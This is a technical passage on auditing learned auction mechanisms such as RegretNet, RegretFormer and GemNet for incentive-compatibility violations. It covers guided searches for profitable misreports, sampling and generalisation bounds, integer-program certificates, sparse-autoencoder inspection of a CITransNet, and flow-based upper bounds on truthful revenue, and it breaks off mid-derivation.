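More computation alone would not have revealed the regret in RegretFormer. A search with RegretNet's settings found less than a tenth as much of it as a search with ALGnet's, despite using far more starts and steps. But ALGnet's shorter steps missed three quarters of the regret in RegretNet, so a tester needs to try several learning rates.

The measured regret also depends on the number of steps. With 300 starting points, ALGnet's measured regret was 0.00014 after 100 steps, 0.00156 after 300 and 0.00463 after 1,000, and it barely changed after that. Increasing the number of starting points to 1,000 raised the final figure by only about 2%.

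Ivanov and colleagues suspected that RegretFormer might owe its revenue to a search that missed profitable lies, so they tested it with lies the search had found for other networks. These gained no more than the lies found for RegretFormer itself. The test can expose a poor search. When they trained a single network on auctions of several sizes, it revealed much more regret in an older design, EquivariantNet, than that design's own search had found. But all of the lies came from the same kind of search, and the best lie against one network may be useless against another, so a policy that passes this test may still have large regret.

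Tightening the regret budget did little to help. With two agents and two items, reducing RegretFormer's budget to a tenth lowered the regret found by its own search from 0.00059 to 0.00004, but the regret found by the guided search fell only from 0.0217 to 0.0183. Training had mostly removed the gains from misreports that RegretFormer's own search could find.

### Single-item lies and the guided search

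You and colleagues begin with a bound that needs no gradients. Let $\text{regret}_{i,j}$ be the most that agent $i$ can gain by misreporting its value for item $j$ alone. Then

$$\text{regret}_i \;\ge\; \max_j\, \text{regret}_{i,j}.$$

An agent's best lie about its whole type gains at least as much as its best lie about a single item, because a lie about one item is also a lie about the whole type. With ten items and 1,000 possible reports per item, testing every lie would take $10^{30}$ evaluations per agent and profile, while testing only single-item lies takes 10,000.

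The bound can prove that a search failed to find the largest gain from lying. For ALGnet with three agents and ten items, single-item lies gained 0.00217 on average, but ALGnet's own search had found a gain of only 0.00156.

Adding up the single-item regrets instead of taking the largest often gives a closer estimate, but the sum can be too high or too low. Here it was 0.00628, compared with 0.00473 from the guided search. As an extreme example of a sum that is too low, suppose a policy gives an agent two items for free if it reports more than 0.9 for both, and otherwise gives it nothing. An agent that values each item at 0.5 gains 1 by misreporting both values but nothing by misreporting either one alone, so the bound and the sum are both zero.

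The guided search uses the best single-item lies as starting points for a gradient search. It has five kinds of starting point:

1. the best lies for all items, combined into one report;
2. for each item, the best lie about that item and the truth about the rest;
3. the combined report with random noise added;
4. the honest report with random noise added;
5. completely random reports.

With ten items, the first two kinds provide 11 starting points, which was enough for RegretNet and ALGnet. For RegretFormer, You and colleagues added 80 of each of the other kinds, with large noise (standard deviation 0.6).

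For ALGnet with two agents and two items, the guided search found a regret of 0.00071 in 1.5 minutes, while an exhaustive search of the grid found 0.00072 in 25.5 hours. With five agents and ten items, where an exhaustive search is impossible, the guided search found 0.00525 in 1.19 hours, while a gradient search from 1,000 random starts found 0.00524 in 216.9 hours.

These comparisons all concern ALGnet, whose regret is small and whose best lies are fairly simple. They don't show that the guided search found the most profitable lies in RegretFormer, so 0.366 is a lower bound too. In the example with two free items, one in 16 honest reports with added noise lands in the profitable region, so at least one of 80 such reports almost certainly would. If the agent had to exaggerate its values for ten items at once, only about one report in a million would land there. The tester needs a certificate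 to rule out a larger regret.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect search covers only the sampled type profiles. Dütting and colleagues prove a *generalisation bound* that relates the sample to the whole distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $L$ training profiles,

$$\text{true mean regret} \;\le\; \text{sample mean regret} + 2\Delta_L + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{L}}.$$

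Here $C$ is a constant, and $\Delta_L$ grows with the size of the network and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$. The $\Delta_L$ term is needed because the weights were trained to make regret small on these same profiles.

The bound shows that enough data will suffice, but it gives no useful number for networks of this size. For example, a RegretNet for three agents and ten items with five hidden layers of 100 units has about 91,000 weights. With 640,000 training profiles and the unspecified constant in $\Delta_L$ set to 1, $\Delta_L$ is more than 3. Regret can't exceed 1, because values are scaled so that all items together are worth at most 1.

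Fresh test profiles are more informative because the weights don't depend on them. With 10,000 of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true mean regret exceeds the sample average by at most 1.2% of the largest possible regret. For ten items worth up to 1 each, that margin is 0.12, which is still wide. The typical sampling error is much smaller unless a few profiles have very large regret, and a sample may miss those profiles. If a search finds no violation in 10,000 profiles, the tester can be 95% confident that the same search would find one in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 profiles.

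Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, use samples to measure violations of Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) instead. For each pair of a true type and a reported type, they average the gain from misreporting over sampled types of the other agents, then take the largest average as their estimate. RegretNet's measure reverses this order by taking the largest gain from misreporting for each type profile and then averaging over profiles.

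The two can differ considerably. The table compares three auctions for one item with two agents, whose values are uniform on [0,1].

| Winner pays | Largest average gain | Mean regret | 99th percentile of regret | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other's bid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half its own bid | 0 | 0.125 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Its own bid | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.86 | 1 |

The half-price auction is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC), so an agent can gain by lying only if it knows the other's bid. The largest average gain is therefore zero, while the mean regret is positive. When winners pay their own bids, the largest average gain is higher than the mean regret, because it is the average gain of the type with the most to gain, while the mean regret averages over all types. Neither measure therefore bounds the other.

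A program can't test every pair of types, so Balcan and colleagues test a grid of types and bound the resulting error. The bound depends on whether the jumps in utility are spread out. Suppose an agent with a value of 1 pays its own bid if it wins, and the other agent's sampled bids are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The best lie gains 0.30 on average, but the best lie on a grid with steps of 0.25 gains only 0.25. If the sampled bids all fall between 0.775 and 0.85, a bid just above 0.85 gains 0.15, but no bid on the same grid gains anything. Such clusters could easily occur among agents that buy the same cloud service at the same list price.

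The margins of error are large here as well. In a single-item auction with two agents where the winner pays their own bid, the formula gives a margin of about 0.15 with 10,000 samples and 0.02 with a million, before adding the error from the grid. Balcan and colleagues work out such margins for several standard auctions but not for neural networks. They don't try to bound the worst-case regret, since sampling from a distribution can't determine a maximum that doesn't depend on it.

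### When the deployed agents are different

Mean regret also depends on how common each type is. Suppose 1% of the tasks in training are very long, and their owners can gain 0.16 by lying while nobody else can gain anything. Mean regret is then 0.0016. If long tasks make up 30% of the tasks after deployment, it rises to 0.048, although the policy hasn't changed. If no type profile becomes more than 30 times as likely as before, mean regret grows at most 30-fold. If entirely new types appear, the old test puts no limit on mean regret. Under an exactly DSIC policy, mean regret is zero however common each type is.

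Balcan and colleagues' measure is less sensitive in one respect, because it takes the maximum over an agent's own type, however rare that type is. But it still averages over the other agents' types, and their distribution may change.

Reports in deployment will probably differ from those in the test even if the agents' types don't. The test assumes that the other agents are honest, but if some of them exaggerate, the policy receives combinations of reports that are rare or absent in the test data. An agent may also report a value outside the training range, such as 3 when all training values were between 0 and 1. The published searches only try lies within that range, so the deployed code should reject out-of-range reports, or the search should include them.

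### A measurement procedure

The following steps combine these methods with a few additional checks:

1. *Draw fresh type profiles.* Use at least 10,000 from the expected mix of agents. Add a separate set with many rare types, extreme values and dishonest reports from the other agents, and report its results separately.
2. *Test simple lies exhaustively.* Sweep the report for each item alone, then for each pair of items. With ten items and 100 values per item, the 45 pairs require 450,000 evaluations per agent and profile, so a few hundred profiles may have to do. By the same argument as for single items, the best of these lies is a lower bound on regret.
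3. *Run several gradient searches.* Use learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and all five kinds of starting point. Record the best misreport visited along the way, not just the last one. Double the number of starts and steps until the result stops rising.
4. *Compare the search with brute force on a small instance.* Train the same architecture on two agents and two items, and test every report on a grid. At the speed of You and colleagues' exhaustive search, 100 profiles would take about 15 minutes. If the gradient search finds noticeably less, change its settings before using it on the full policy.
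5. *Plant a violation.* Change the code so that an unusual combination of reports earns a discount of known size, and see whether the search finds it. Unlike the small instance, this tests the search at full scale.
6. *Publish the distribution of regret.* Give the mean, the 99th percentile and the maximum, along with the search settings, and state that all of them are lower bounds.

Regret should also be compared with what honest agents earn. In the half-price auction, an honest agent's average utility is 0.167, so a mean regret of 0.125 is 75% of that utility. If honest agents earn almost nothing, as when winners pay their own bids, the value of their allocation is a better basis for comparison.

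### Whether a small regret is good enough

Software agents may need very little computation to find a profitable lie, which weakens the usual defence of a small regret, that finding the lie takes more effort than it is worth. The guided search for five agents and ten items covered 10,000 profiles in 1.19 hours, or less than a tenth of a second for each agent's lie in each profile. However, the search had access to the network's weights and the other agents' reports. An agent that has neither must learn by trial and error, so the largest average gain is a better guide than the mean regret to what it could gain by lying.

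A small regret doesn't guarantee that the published revenue is nearly right either, as Hart and Reny's example of the indifferent buyer showed. But a stricter regret budget can push revenue below what an exactly truthful auction earns. When Ivanov and colleagues cut the budget to 0.01% of revenue, RegretNet's revenue for three agents and ten items fell from 5.59 to 5.02. Selling each item in its own Myerson auction is exactly truthful and earns 5.31. They acknowledge that such classic auctions may be the better choice when violations of truthfulness are highly undesirable.

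Another option is to turn an approximately truthful policy into an exactly truthful one. With one agent, this only requires a discount. List every outcome that the policy can produce, reduce all prices by a fraction $\eta$, and let the agent choose. The result is a menu, so it is DSIC. To bound the lost revenue, suppose the original policy gave an agent with values $v$ the allocation $x$ at price $p$, with a regret of $\varepsilon$, and the agent now chooses $x'$, which originally cost $p'$. Then

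$$v\cdot x' - (1-\eta)p' \;\ge\; v\cdot x - (1-\eta)p \quad\text{and}\quad v\cdot x' - p' \;\le\; v\cdot x - p + \varepsilon.$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives $p' \ge p - \varepsilon/\eta$. If the original revenue was $R$ and the mean regret $\bar\varepsilon$, the new revenue is at least

$$(1-\eta)\,(R - \bar\varepsilon/\eta).$$

The best discount is $\sqrt{\bar\varepsilon/R}$, which reduces revenue by at most about $2\sqrt{\bar\varepsilon R}$. Because of the square root, this limit can be much larger than the regret itself. For one agent and two items with uniform values, You and colleagues measured a revenue of 0.553 and a regret of 0.00023 for RegretNet. A 2% discount guarantees a revenue of 0.531, which is less than the 0.544 from selling the items only as a pair at a fixed price. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 1% would require regret to be about 0.0025%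 of revenue. The actual loss may be much smaller, and the operator can measure it by simulating which offers honest agents would choose.

With several agents, separate menus can allocate the same item twice, as with GemNet. Daskalakis and Weinberg's 2012 transformation avoids this but achieves only BIC. For each agent, it draws a set of types from the assumed distribution. A VCG auction between the agent and simulated competitors then determines which of these types the original policy receives as the agent's report. These reports follow the original distribution, so the policy runs as before and never allocates an item twice. The bound on revenue loss again grows with the square root of the regret. The method also requires independent types, a correct distribution and many extra runs of the policy to estimate what each type would receive.

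Conitzer, Feng and colleagues later found a way to make an approximately Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) policy fully BIC while preserving welfare and losing little revenue. Their method assumes a limit on how much any type, however rare, can gain by misreporting. When only the average regret is known, as for policies like RegretNet, they obtain the same guarantee if all types are equally likely, and prove that it is impossible in general if they are not.

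## Proving a bound on regret and inspecting the network

A search for profitable lies can't show that no better lie exists, however long it runs, but for a small network, solving an optimisation program can. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) rebuilt RegretNet so that finding an agent's best misreport becomes an integer program, which a solver can solve to a proven maximum.

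### From a search to a proof

The method relies on the network being piecewise linear. Suppose a policy for one agent and one item gives the agent the item with probability $b$, its report, and charges

$$p(b) = 0.25\,b + 0.5\max(0,\, b - 0.5).$$

The second term is a single ReLU unit. An agent with a value of 0.6 has utility $0.6b - p(b)$. If it reports at most 0.5, the unit is off and the utility is $0.35b$, which is highest at $b = 0.5$. If it reports more than 0.5, the unit is on and the utility is $0.25 - 0.15b$, which falls as $b$ rises. The agent's maximum utility is therefore 0.175. Its utility from reporting truthfully is 0.16, so its regret is exactly 0.015.

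A network with 128 units has about $10^{38}$ combinations of units that are on or off, far too many to try one by one. The program instead has a yes-or-no variable $\delta$ for each unit. If the unit's input $h$ always lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$, four constraints force its output $y$ to equal $\max(0, h)$:

$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge h,\qquad y \le u\,\delta,\qquad y \le h - l\,(1-\delta).$$

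When $\delta = 0$, the first and third constraints force $y = 0$, and when $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth force $y = h$.

The solver first allows every $\delta$ to be a fraction, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program whose solution never underestimates the gain from the best lie. It then fixes the variables one after another and discards any branch whose upper bound is below the gain from the best lie found so far. When no branches are left, that lie is the best possible. If the solver runs out of time, the highest remaining upper bound is still a valid but looser certificate.

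RegretNet's allocation network ends in a softmax, which is not piecewise linear. Curry and colleagues replace it with a *sparsemax*, which subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero. The amount subtracted is the one that makes the final values add up to 1. Scores of 1.2 and 0.6 become probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and scores of 2 and 0.5 become 1 and 0. They also replace the S-shaped function that produces the payment fraction with a similar piecewise linear one.

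### The difficulty with individual rationality

RegretNet guarantees individual rationality by charging each agent a fraction of its allocation's reported value. The fraction, the allocation and the report all change as the agent considers different lies, so the payment contains products of variables, which a linear program can't represent. (The allocation's *true* value causes no trouble, because the true type is fixed.)

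One solution is to keep the products and use a slower solver that can handle them. The other is to let the network output payments directly and penalise it during training for charging agents more than their allocation is worth. The second approach made training unstable, so Curry and colleagues first trained an ordinary RegretNet and then trained the new network to copy its outputs.

With the penalty, about 5% of honest agents paid too much, by at most 0.0083 in the test. Exempting just those agents from payment would change the rule and invalidate the certificates. A flat refund of 0.0083 to every agent would leave regret unchanged, because the size of the refund doesn't depend on the agent's report. For two agents, the refund would cost about 2% of revenue. However, agents outside the test may overpay by more than 0.0083.

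### What the certificates found

The main tests used two items with values uniform on [0,1]. "Stable units" means that training also encouraged each ReLU unit to stay on, or stay off, for all reports, so that the program needs fewer yes-or-no variables. Paired figures are for the first and second agent, in that order.

| Agents | Individual rationality | Stable units | Seconds per certificate | Revenue | Regret found by search | Certified regret |
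|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | built in | no | 25.6 | 0.593 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 1 | built in | yes | 7.2 | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 1 | penalty | yes | 0.03 | 0.568 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| 2 | built in | no | 13.9 / 17.4 | 0.876 | 0.009 / 0.007 | 0.014 / 0.011 |
| 2 | built in | yes | 5.8 / 7.5 | 0.874 | 0.008 / 0.008 | 0.013 / 0.012 |
| 2 | penalty | yes | 5.5 / 2.5 | 0.882 | 0.006 / 0.011 | 0.011 / 0.017 |

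The gradient search found 53% to 84% of the certified regret in 1,000 steps. The two columns come from different random profiles, but the gap is far too large to be sampling error.

Curry and colleagues describe the regrets as low, usually below 1% of the largest possible utility, which is 2. The regrets look larger relative to what honest agents earn. Two agents can obtain a total value of at most 1.33 on average. In the fifth row, the seller receives 0.874 of this, leaving each agent at most 0.23, so a regret of 0.0125 is at least 5% of an honest agent's utility. Regret also varied widely across profiles, reaching about 0.1 in a few.

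They certified 250 profiles for each of the larger auctions, using the penalty for individual rationality. A certificate took 161 seconds on average for two agents and three items, 5 seconds for three agents and two items, and 72 seconds for three agents and three items. Adding items slows the solver more than adding agents does, because each item gives an agent another value to lie about, while each certificate covers only one agent's lies. At 72 seconds per certificate, certifying all three agents on 1,000 profiles would take 60 hours.

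### One profile at a time

A certificate covers every possible misreport by one agent, but only for one true type and one set of reports from the others. In the example with one ReLU unit, agents with values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 all have a regret of exactly zero. A tester who certified only those five types would find no incentive to misreport, but an agent with a value of 0.375 can gain 0.0156 by reporting 0.5.

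Certifying random profiles removes search error but not sampling error. If 1,000 certified profiles have a mean regret of 0.013, the true mean could still be as high as 0.09 at 95% confidence.

### Covering a whole region of types

To cover the types between certified profiles, a tester needs to know how fast regret can change. Suppose that all values are at most 1 and that, when every report moves by at most $d$, no allocation probability moves by more than $L_a d$ and no payment by more than $L_p d$. With $m$ items, changing an agent's true values by at most $d$ each then changes its regret by at most

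$$(m + m L_a + L_p)\,d.$$

The first term arises because a lie's gain depends on the true values, and the other two because the honest report moves with them.

In the example, $m = 1$, $L_a = 1$ and $L_p = 0.75$, so regret changes by at most $2.75d$. Every type is within 0.125 of one of the five certified types, which proves only that regret never exceeds 0.34. With 101 certificates, at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, every type is within 0.005 of a certified one. The highest certified regret is then 0.0156, and the bound is 0.0156 + 0.0138, or about 0.029, which is almost twice the true maximum.

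The computation required rises steeply with more agents and items. If the other agents' reports can move too, they also affect what the agent gains by lying, and the bound becomes $(m + 2mL_a + 2L_p)\,d$. For two agents and two items with $L_a = 2$ and $L_p = 1$, this is $12d$. To add no more than 0.1 to the certified regret, the grid needs 60 points for each of the four values, or 13 million profiles. At 5.8 seconds each, certifying a single agent would take over two years on one machine. Limiting the addition to 0.01 would take 10,000 times as long. With three agents and three items and the same constants, even an addition of 0.1 would require about $10^{17}$ profiles.

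These constants are also optimistic. Good auctions switch abruptly between outcomes, and if a network moves an item from one agent to another while a report changes by 0.02, $L_a$ is at least 50. GemNet's price adjustment uses a similar argument but avoids this problem because its networks produce menus, and an agent's choice from a menu can jump even when the menu hardly changes. Wang and colleagues divide each layer's weights by their largest singular value (the most that the layer can stretch an input), which often keeps $L_a$ between 0.00001 and 0.0001. The probabilities in these menus then barely depend on the other agents' reports, and only the prices respond to them.

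If the operator needs only Bayesian incentive compatibility, a grid can work despite the jumps. The bound by Balcan and colleagues replaces a single Lipschitz constant with the rate at which utility changes between jumps and the number of the $N$ sampled utility functions that jump within any small region. If at most $k$ functions jump in any such region, the jumps add $8k/N$ to the error. With 10,000 samples and $k = 50$, that is 0.04. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024) derives similar bounds for auctions whose bidders follow strategies other than truthful bidding.

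A program can also avoid the grid by treating the true types as variables. It then needs two copies of the network, one for the honest report and one for the lie, and must multiply true values by allocation probabilities. These products are as hard to handle as those in RegretNet's payments. In the example, such a program would find the true maximum of 0.0156 directly.

Some properties can be checked without multiplying variables. Checking monotonicity for a single item requires comparing only allocations, so the programs of Guo and colleagues remain linear even though they cover every combination of bids. Checking $n$ agents takes $n^2$ programs, or 25 for five agents.

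Guo (2023), in *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, applied the same approach to a project that several agents finance together, with part of their VCG payments returned to them. A network sets the returned amounts, a program finds the type profiles that most violate the designer's constraints, and training continues on those profiles. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (2026), the exact check showed that worst-case results estimated from samples had been substantially too favourable. The method also found the optimal mechanisms for up to five agents, though only with tiny networks.

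### Progress in scale

The largest network checked was Decima, a learned job scheduler for computing clusters, which Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) examined in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*. Decima scores the stages of all waiting jobs and runs the stage with the highest score next. They asked whether the owner of a job that is not next could make it next by overstating its duration and number of tasks up to 20-fold. Because the scheduler charges nothing, the verification program only has to compare scores.

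For ten jobs, the network had 140 layers and about 11,000 units. To avoid branching on so many units, the tool first works forwards from the possible reports to compute a range for every unit's value. It then assumes that a lie succeeds and works backwards to find the values the units would need. In one small example, the forward ranges put a unit between −0.1 and 1, while a successful lie would require it to be at most −1.5. These ranges don't overlap, so no successful lie exists and the solver doesn't have to branch. With a limit of one hour per case, the tool settled 233 of 298 cases using forward ranges alone, and 275 when it also worked backwards.

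Wu and colleagues report 257 proofs of truthfulness, 20 profitable lies and 28 undecided cases. These add up to 305 instead of 298, so at least one figure is wrong. They chose moments when the two leading jobs had similar scores, so profitable lies are probably rarer in normal operation. But for a compute provider, 20 proven cases of jumping the queue by lying are enough to reject the claim that the scheduler is truthful.

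The table compares the three methods.

| Method | What it proves | Largest case | True types covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry and colleagues | maximum gain from lying | 3 agents, 3 items | one profile |
| Wu and colleagues | no lie puts the job next | 10 jobs, about 11,000 units | one state of the queue |
| Guo and colleagues | monotonicity | 5 agents, 1 item, very small network | all profiles |

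Neither of the later methods certifies regret for an auction larger than Curry and colleagues' three agents and three items.

### Inspecting a fixed network from inside

Curry and colleagues' certificates require a network with a suitable architecture, so an operator whose policy is a transformer would have to retrain it first. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a trained CITransNet without changing its weights. The main test uses two agents and five items.

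For each agent and item, CITransNet computes a hidden state of 64 numbers, each of which may mix several kinds of information. Kong and colleagues train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites this state as a combination of at most 32 features from a list of 512. Replacing the original states with the rewritten ones changed the allocation probabilities by 0.003 in total and the payments by 0.0005 on average, so the features preserve nearly everything the policy uses.

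A language model then describes each feature, based on auctions where the feature is active and auctions where it is inactive. To test the descriptions, a separate run of the model uses them to predict whether the feature will be active in new auctions. Its predictions of activity were right 63% of the time, and it identified 67% of the active cases. Guessing would give about 50% for both, so the descriptions are informative, but they are often wrong.

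The more important test changes a feature's strength and measures the effect on the auction. Kong and colleagues multiply the feature by 0 (which removes it), 0.5, 1 (which leaves it unchanged) and 2. For 165 of the 512 features, an outcome such as revenue or an agent's utility moved steadily in the direction predicted beforehand. They then search again for profitable lies at each strength. The table shows how many of these features had a statistically significant effect on regret, and gives the results for two other networks.

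| Network | Features that steer an outcome | Raise regret | Lower regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 5 items | 165 | 26 | 17 |
| 2 agents, 1 item | 106 | 37 | 43 |
| 2 agents, 5 items, agents and items of fixed kinds | 142 | 43 | 10 |

In the main network, the largest effects came from features linked to an agent's utility or to the share of its allocation's value that it pays. One of them, F335, tends to be active when an agent wins nearly everything at a low price. Doubling it raised mean regret by 0.033, plausibly by enlarging a discount that other types can get by imitating that agent. The largest reduction in regret was much smaller, less than 0.001 per unit of strength, partly because regret can't fall below zero.

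A designer can use these results to identify which internal quantities make lying profitable and which parts of the pricing need attention. In the single-item network, one feature also distinguished auctions where the item goes unsold under Myerson's rule from those where it sells. Doubling this feature brought the allocations and payments slightly closer to Myerson's, which suggests that whether the network sells the item depends partly on this feature.

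None of this sets an upper bound on what an agent could gain from its best lie. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they measure regret by searching for profitable lies. Their search takes 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.001, which with their optimiser moves each reported value by roughly 0.2 at most. If changing a feature moves the best lie out of reach of every starting point, measured regret falls even though true regret may not.

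The features may also miss a violation. The autoencoder learned from auctions in the training distribution, so its features may poorly describe the hidden state that an unusual lie produces. Its average payment error of 0.0005 is small for describing the policy but could hide or create a regret of similar size. A feature's effect is also averaged over many auctions, so it may not reveal the worst lie, which may work in only one of them.

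An auditor could still use the features to decide which profiles to search more thoroughly. Profiles in which F335 is strongly active would be good candidates for a longer search with several learning rates. If the search finds a profitable lie, the auditor can confirm it without the autoencoder by running the original network on the honest report and on the lie.

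## Testing reported revenue against an upper bound

If a policy collects more revenue from honest agents than any truthful (DSIC) and individually rational mechanism could, it must violate at least one of those two conditions. The test requires only honest reports and an upper bound on the revenue of such mechanisms, so the tester doesn't have to search for profitable lies.

Liu, Liu and Wang (2026) prove in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* that computing the exact maximum revenue from selling several items is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting all solutions of problems such as subset sum), even with only one agent or only two items. Jiang and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound on that maximum.

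### From truthfulness constraints to a bound

Rounding every value up to a point on a grid leaves a finite number of types. A linear program then describes the best truthful mechanism on the grid. Its variables are the allocation probabilities $x_{ij}(v)$ and payments $p_i(v)$ for every type profile $v$. It maximises expected payments, subject to the constraints that the probabilities for each item add up to at most 1 and that no agent gains by reporting another type. Staying out counts as one more report, $\varnothing$, for which an agent receives nothing and pays nothing, so the truthfulness constraints also ensure individual rationality.

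Each truthfulness constraint has a margin, which is the agent's utility from reporting honestly minus its utility from a particular lie. We multiply each margin by a number $\lambda \ge 0$, called a *multiplier*, and add the results to revenue. A truthful mechanism has no negative margins, so this sum is at least as large as its revenue. The highest value of the sum across all mechanisms, truthful or not, is therefore an upper bound on the revenue of any truthful mechanism.

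This bound is infinite if changing some payment can raise the sum without limit. To prevent that, the payments have to cancel out. If $f(v)$ is the probability of profile $v$, and the others' reports are fixed, they cancel when

$$\sum_{v_i'} \lambda(v_i, v_i') + \lambda(v_i, \varnothing) \;=\; f(v) + \sum_{v_i'} \lambda(v_i', v_i).$$

This condition is called *flow conservation*. If each type $v$ is a node in a network of pipes, it receives $f(v)$ from outside plus any flow from other types, and all of it must flow out to other types or to the exit $\varnothing$.

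With the payments gone, each allocation probability is multiplied by $f(v)$ and by a virtual value,

$$\Phi_{ij}(v) = v_{ij} - \frac{1}{f(v)}\sum_{v_i'} \lambda(v_i', v_i)\,(v'_{ij} - v_{ij}).$$

As in Myerson's formula, the subtracted term reflects the cost of keeping other types from imitating this one. The sum is largest when each item goes to the agent with the highest virtual value, or to nobody if all are negative, so

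$$\text{revenue} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \max\big(0,\, \max_i \Phi_{ij}(v)\big)\Big].$$

Cai, Devanur and Weinberg developed this argument for BIC mechanisms in *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design* (2018). For DSIC mechanisms, the flow can differ for each set of reports by the others, because truthfulness has to hold for each set separately.

For example, suppose one agent values each of two items at 1 or 2 with equal probability, so each of its four types has probability 1/4. The table gives one possible flow.

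| Type | Arrives from other types | Flows on to | Virtual values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 | (1, 2) and (2, 1), 1/8 each | 2 and 2 |
| (1, 2) | 1/8 | (1, 1), 3/8 | 0.5 and 2 |
| (2, 1) | 1/8 | (1, 1), 3/8 | 2 and 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3/4 | exit, 1 | −0.5 and −0.5 |

The bound is (4 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 0)/4 = 2.25. Selling the pair for 3 earns 2.25, so no truthful rule does better. A policy that gives the agent both items and charges 80% of their reported value would appear to earn 2.4, which is above the bound, so the tester could reject it without testing any misreports.

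Any flow that satisfies the condition gives a valid bound, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. If each type's flow went straight to the exit, the virtual values would equal the values and the bound would be 3, the agent's average value for the pair.

### A network that always gives a valid bound

With two agents, two items and 50 grid points per value, each agent has 2,500 types and more than 15 billion multipliers. Jiang and colleagues train a neural network to produce them. Even a slight violation of flow conservation would invalidate the bound, so the network outputs shares of the flow rather than the multipliers themselves. Given the other agents' reports, it determines what share of the flow from each of the agent's types goes to each other type and to the exit. A small minimum share always goes to the exit, so no flow can circulate forever.

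The amounts then follow from a system of linear equations,

$$\mu = \nu + \Pi^{\top}\mu,$$

where $\nu$ contains the amounts entering from outside, $\Pi$ the shares that go to other types, and $\mu$ the total flow through each type. The solution conserves flow whatever the network's weights are, apart from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Training lowers the bound on sampled type profiles, and the final figure is an exact sum over the whole grid, so it contains no sampling error.

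For two agents and two items with 10 points per value, the network's bound was 1.023, while the linear program's exact solution was 1.021. With 12 points, the linear program was too large to solve.

### From the grid to continuous values

Rounding values up usually makes the grid bound too high for the original distribution. But the bound could also be too low, because the best possible revenue can fall when values rise if there are several items. A tester therefore needs a proof that the bound holds for values between the grid points.

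Jiang and colleagues provide one for uniform values by *lifting* the flow. If flow goes from grid point A to grid point B, each type that rounds up to A sends flow to the type in the same position relative to B. The two types differ by exactly as much as A and B do, so the subtracted term in the virtual value stays the same. If $v$ rounds up to $w$, then

$$\Phi_{ij}(v) = \Phi_{ij}(w) - (w_{ij} - v_{ij}).$$

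Suppose there is one agent and one item, with the agent's value uniform on [0,1] and a grid of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the flow moves down one point at a time, the virtual values are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, matching Myerson's $2v - 1$. The grid bound is 0.375, and lifting reduces it to 0.3125. The true optimum is 0.25. With $K$ grid points, where $K$ is even, the lifted bound is $0.25 + 1/(4K)$.

The published proof for continuous values mistakenly spreads each flow evenly over all types that round up to B, which does not produce the formula above (in the example, the bound would be 0.323). Keeping the relative positions instead gives the formula, so the published bounds for uniform values are still correct.

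### GemNet and RegretNet

The table compares the bounds with three auctions for values uniform on [0,1].

| | 2 agents, 2 items | 3 agents, 2 items |
|---|---|---|
| Each item in its own Myerson auction | 0.833 | 1.063 |
| GemNet | 0.876 | 1.079 |
| RegretNet | 0.908 | 1.111 |
| Upper bound | 0.892 | 1.120 |
| RegretNet's measured regret | 0.001 | 0.002 |

With two agents, RegretNet earns more than any truthful auction could. As Ivanov and colleagues note, it always satisfies individual rationality, so the excess must come from violations of truthfulness. If a policy doesn't guarantee individual rationality, the excess might instead come from something like an entry fee.

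The network may be RegretFormer rather than RegretNet. In their tables, Wang and colleagues list the better of the two under RegretNet's name, and their figure for this auction is also 0.908. If RegretFormer produced that figure, the true regret is probably much higher than 0.001, because the guided search by You and colleagues found a regret of 0.0217 for RegretFormer with two agents and two items.

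GemNet builds truthful menus, so its revenue is a lower bound on the optimal revenue if it never assigns the same item to more than one agent. For two agents, the optimal revenue then lies between 0.876 and 0.892. GemNet earns at least 98% of the optimum, and selling the items separately, which requires no training, earns at least 93%. GemNet has two conflicting published figures for this auction, 0.878 and 0.898. The higher one exceeds the upper bound of 0.892, so it cannot be the revenue of a truthful auction.

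Whether RegretNet fails depends on how fine the grid is:

| Points per value | Grid bound | Lifted bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.023 | 0.944 |
| 25 | 0.943 | 0.912 |
| 50 | 0.908 | 0.892 |

With 25 grid points, RegretNet would have passed, and with 50 it fails only because of the lifting. The result also depends on the grid with one agent and two items, where the optimum is 0.549. Dütting and colleagues report a revenue of 0.554 for RegretNet. This passes against the lifted bound for 50 points, 0.558, but fails against the one for 200 points, 0.552. A tester whose policy passes narrowly should therefore repeat the test with a finer grid.

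The policy's revenue is an average over sampled profiles, so it also has a margin of error. In the auction with two agents, revenue per profile lies between 0 and 2. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 24,000 honest profiles are enough to establish an excess of 0.016 with 95% confidence. Running the policy that many times takes little compute compared with searching for lies.

### How much regret an excess implies

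With one agent, an excess also implies a minimum regret. *Auction learning as a two-player game* (2020) shows that a policy with revenue $P$ and mean regret $\varepsilon$ can be converted into a truthful one that earns $(\sqrt P - \sqrt\varepsilon)^2$, using the discount described in the section on measuring regret. This can't exceed the upper bound $B$, so whenever $P$ is greater than $B$,

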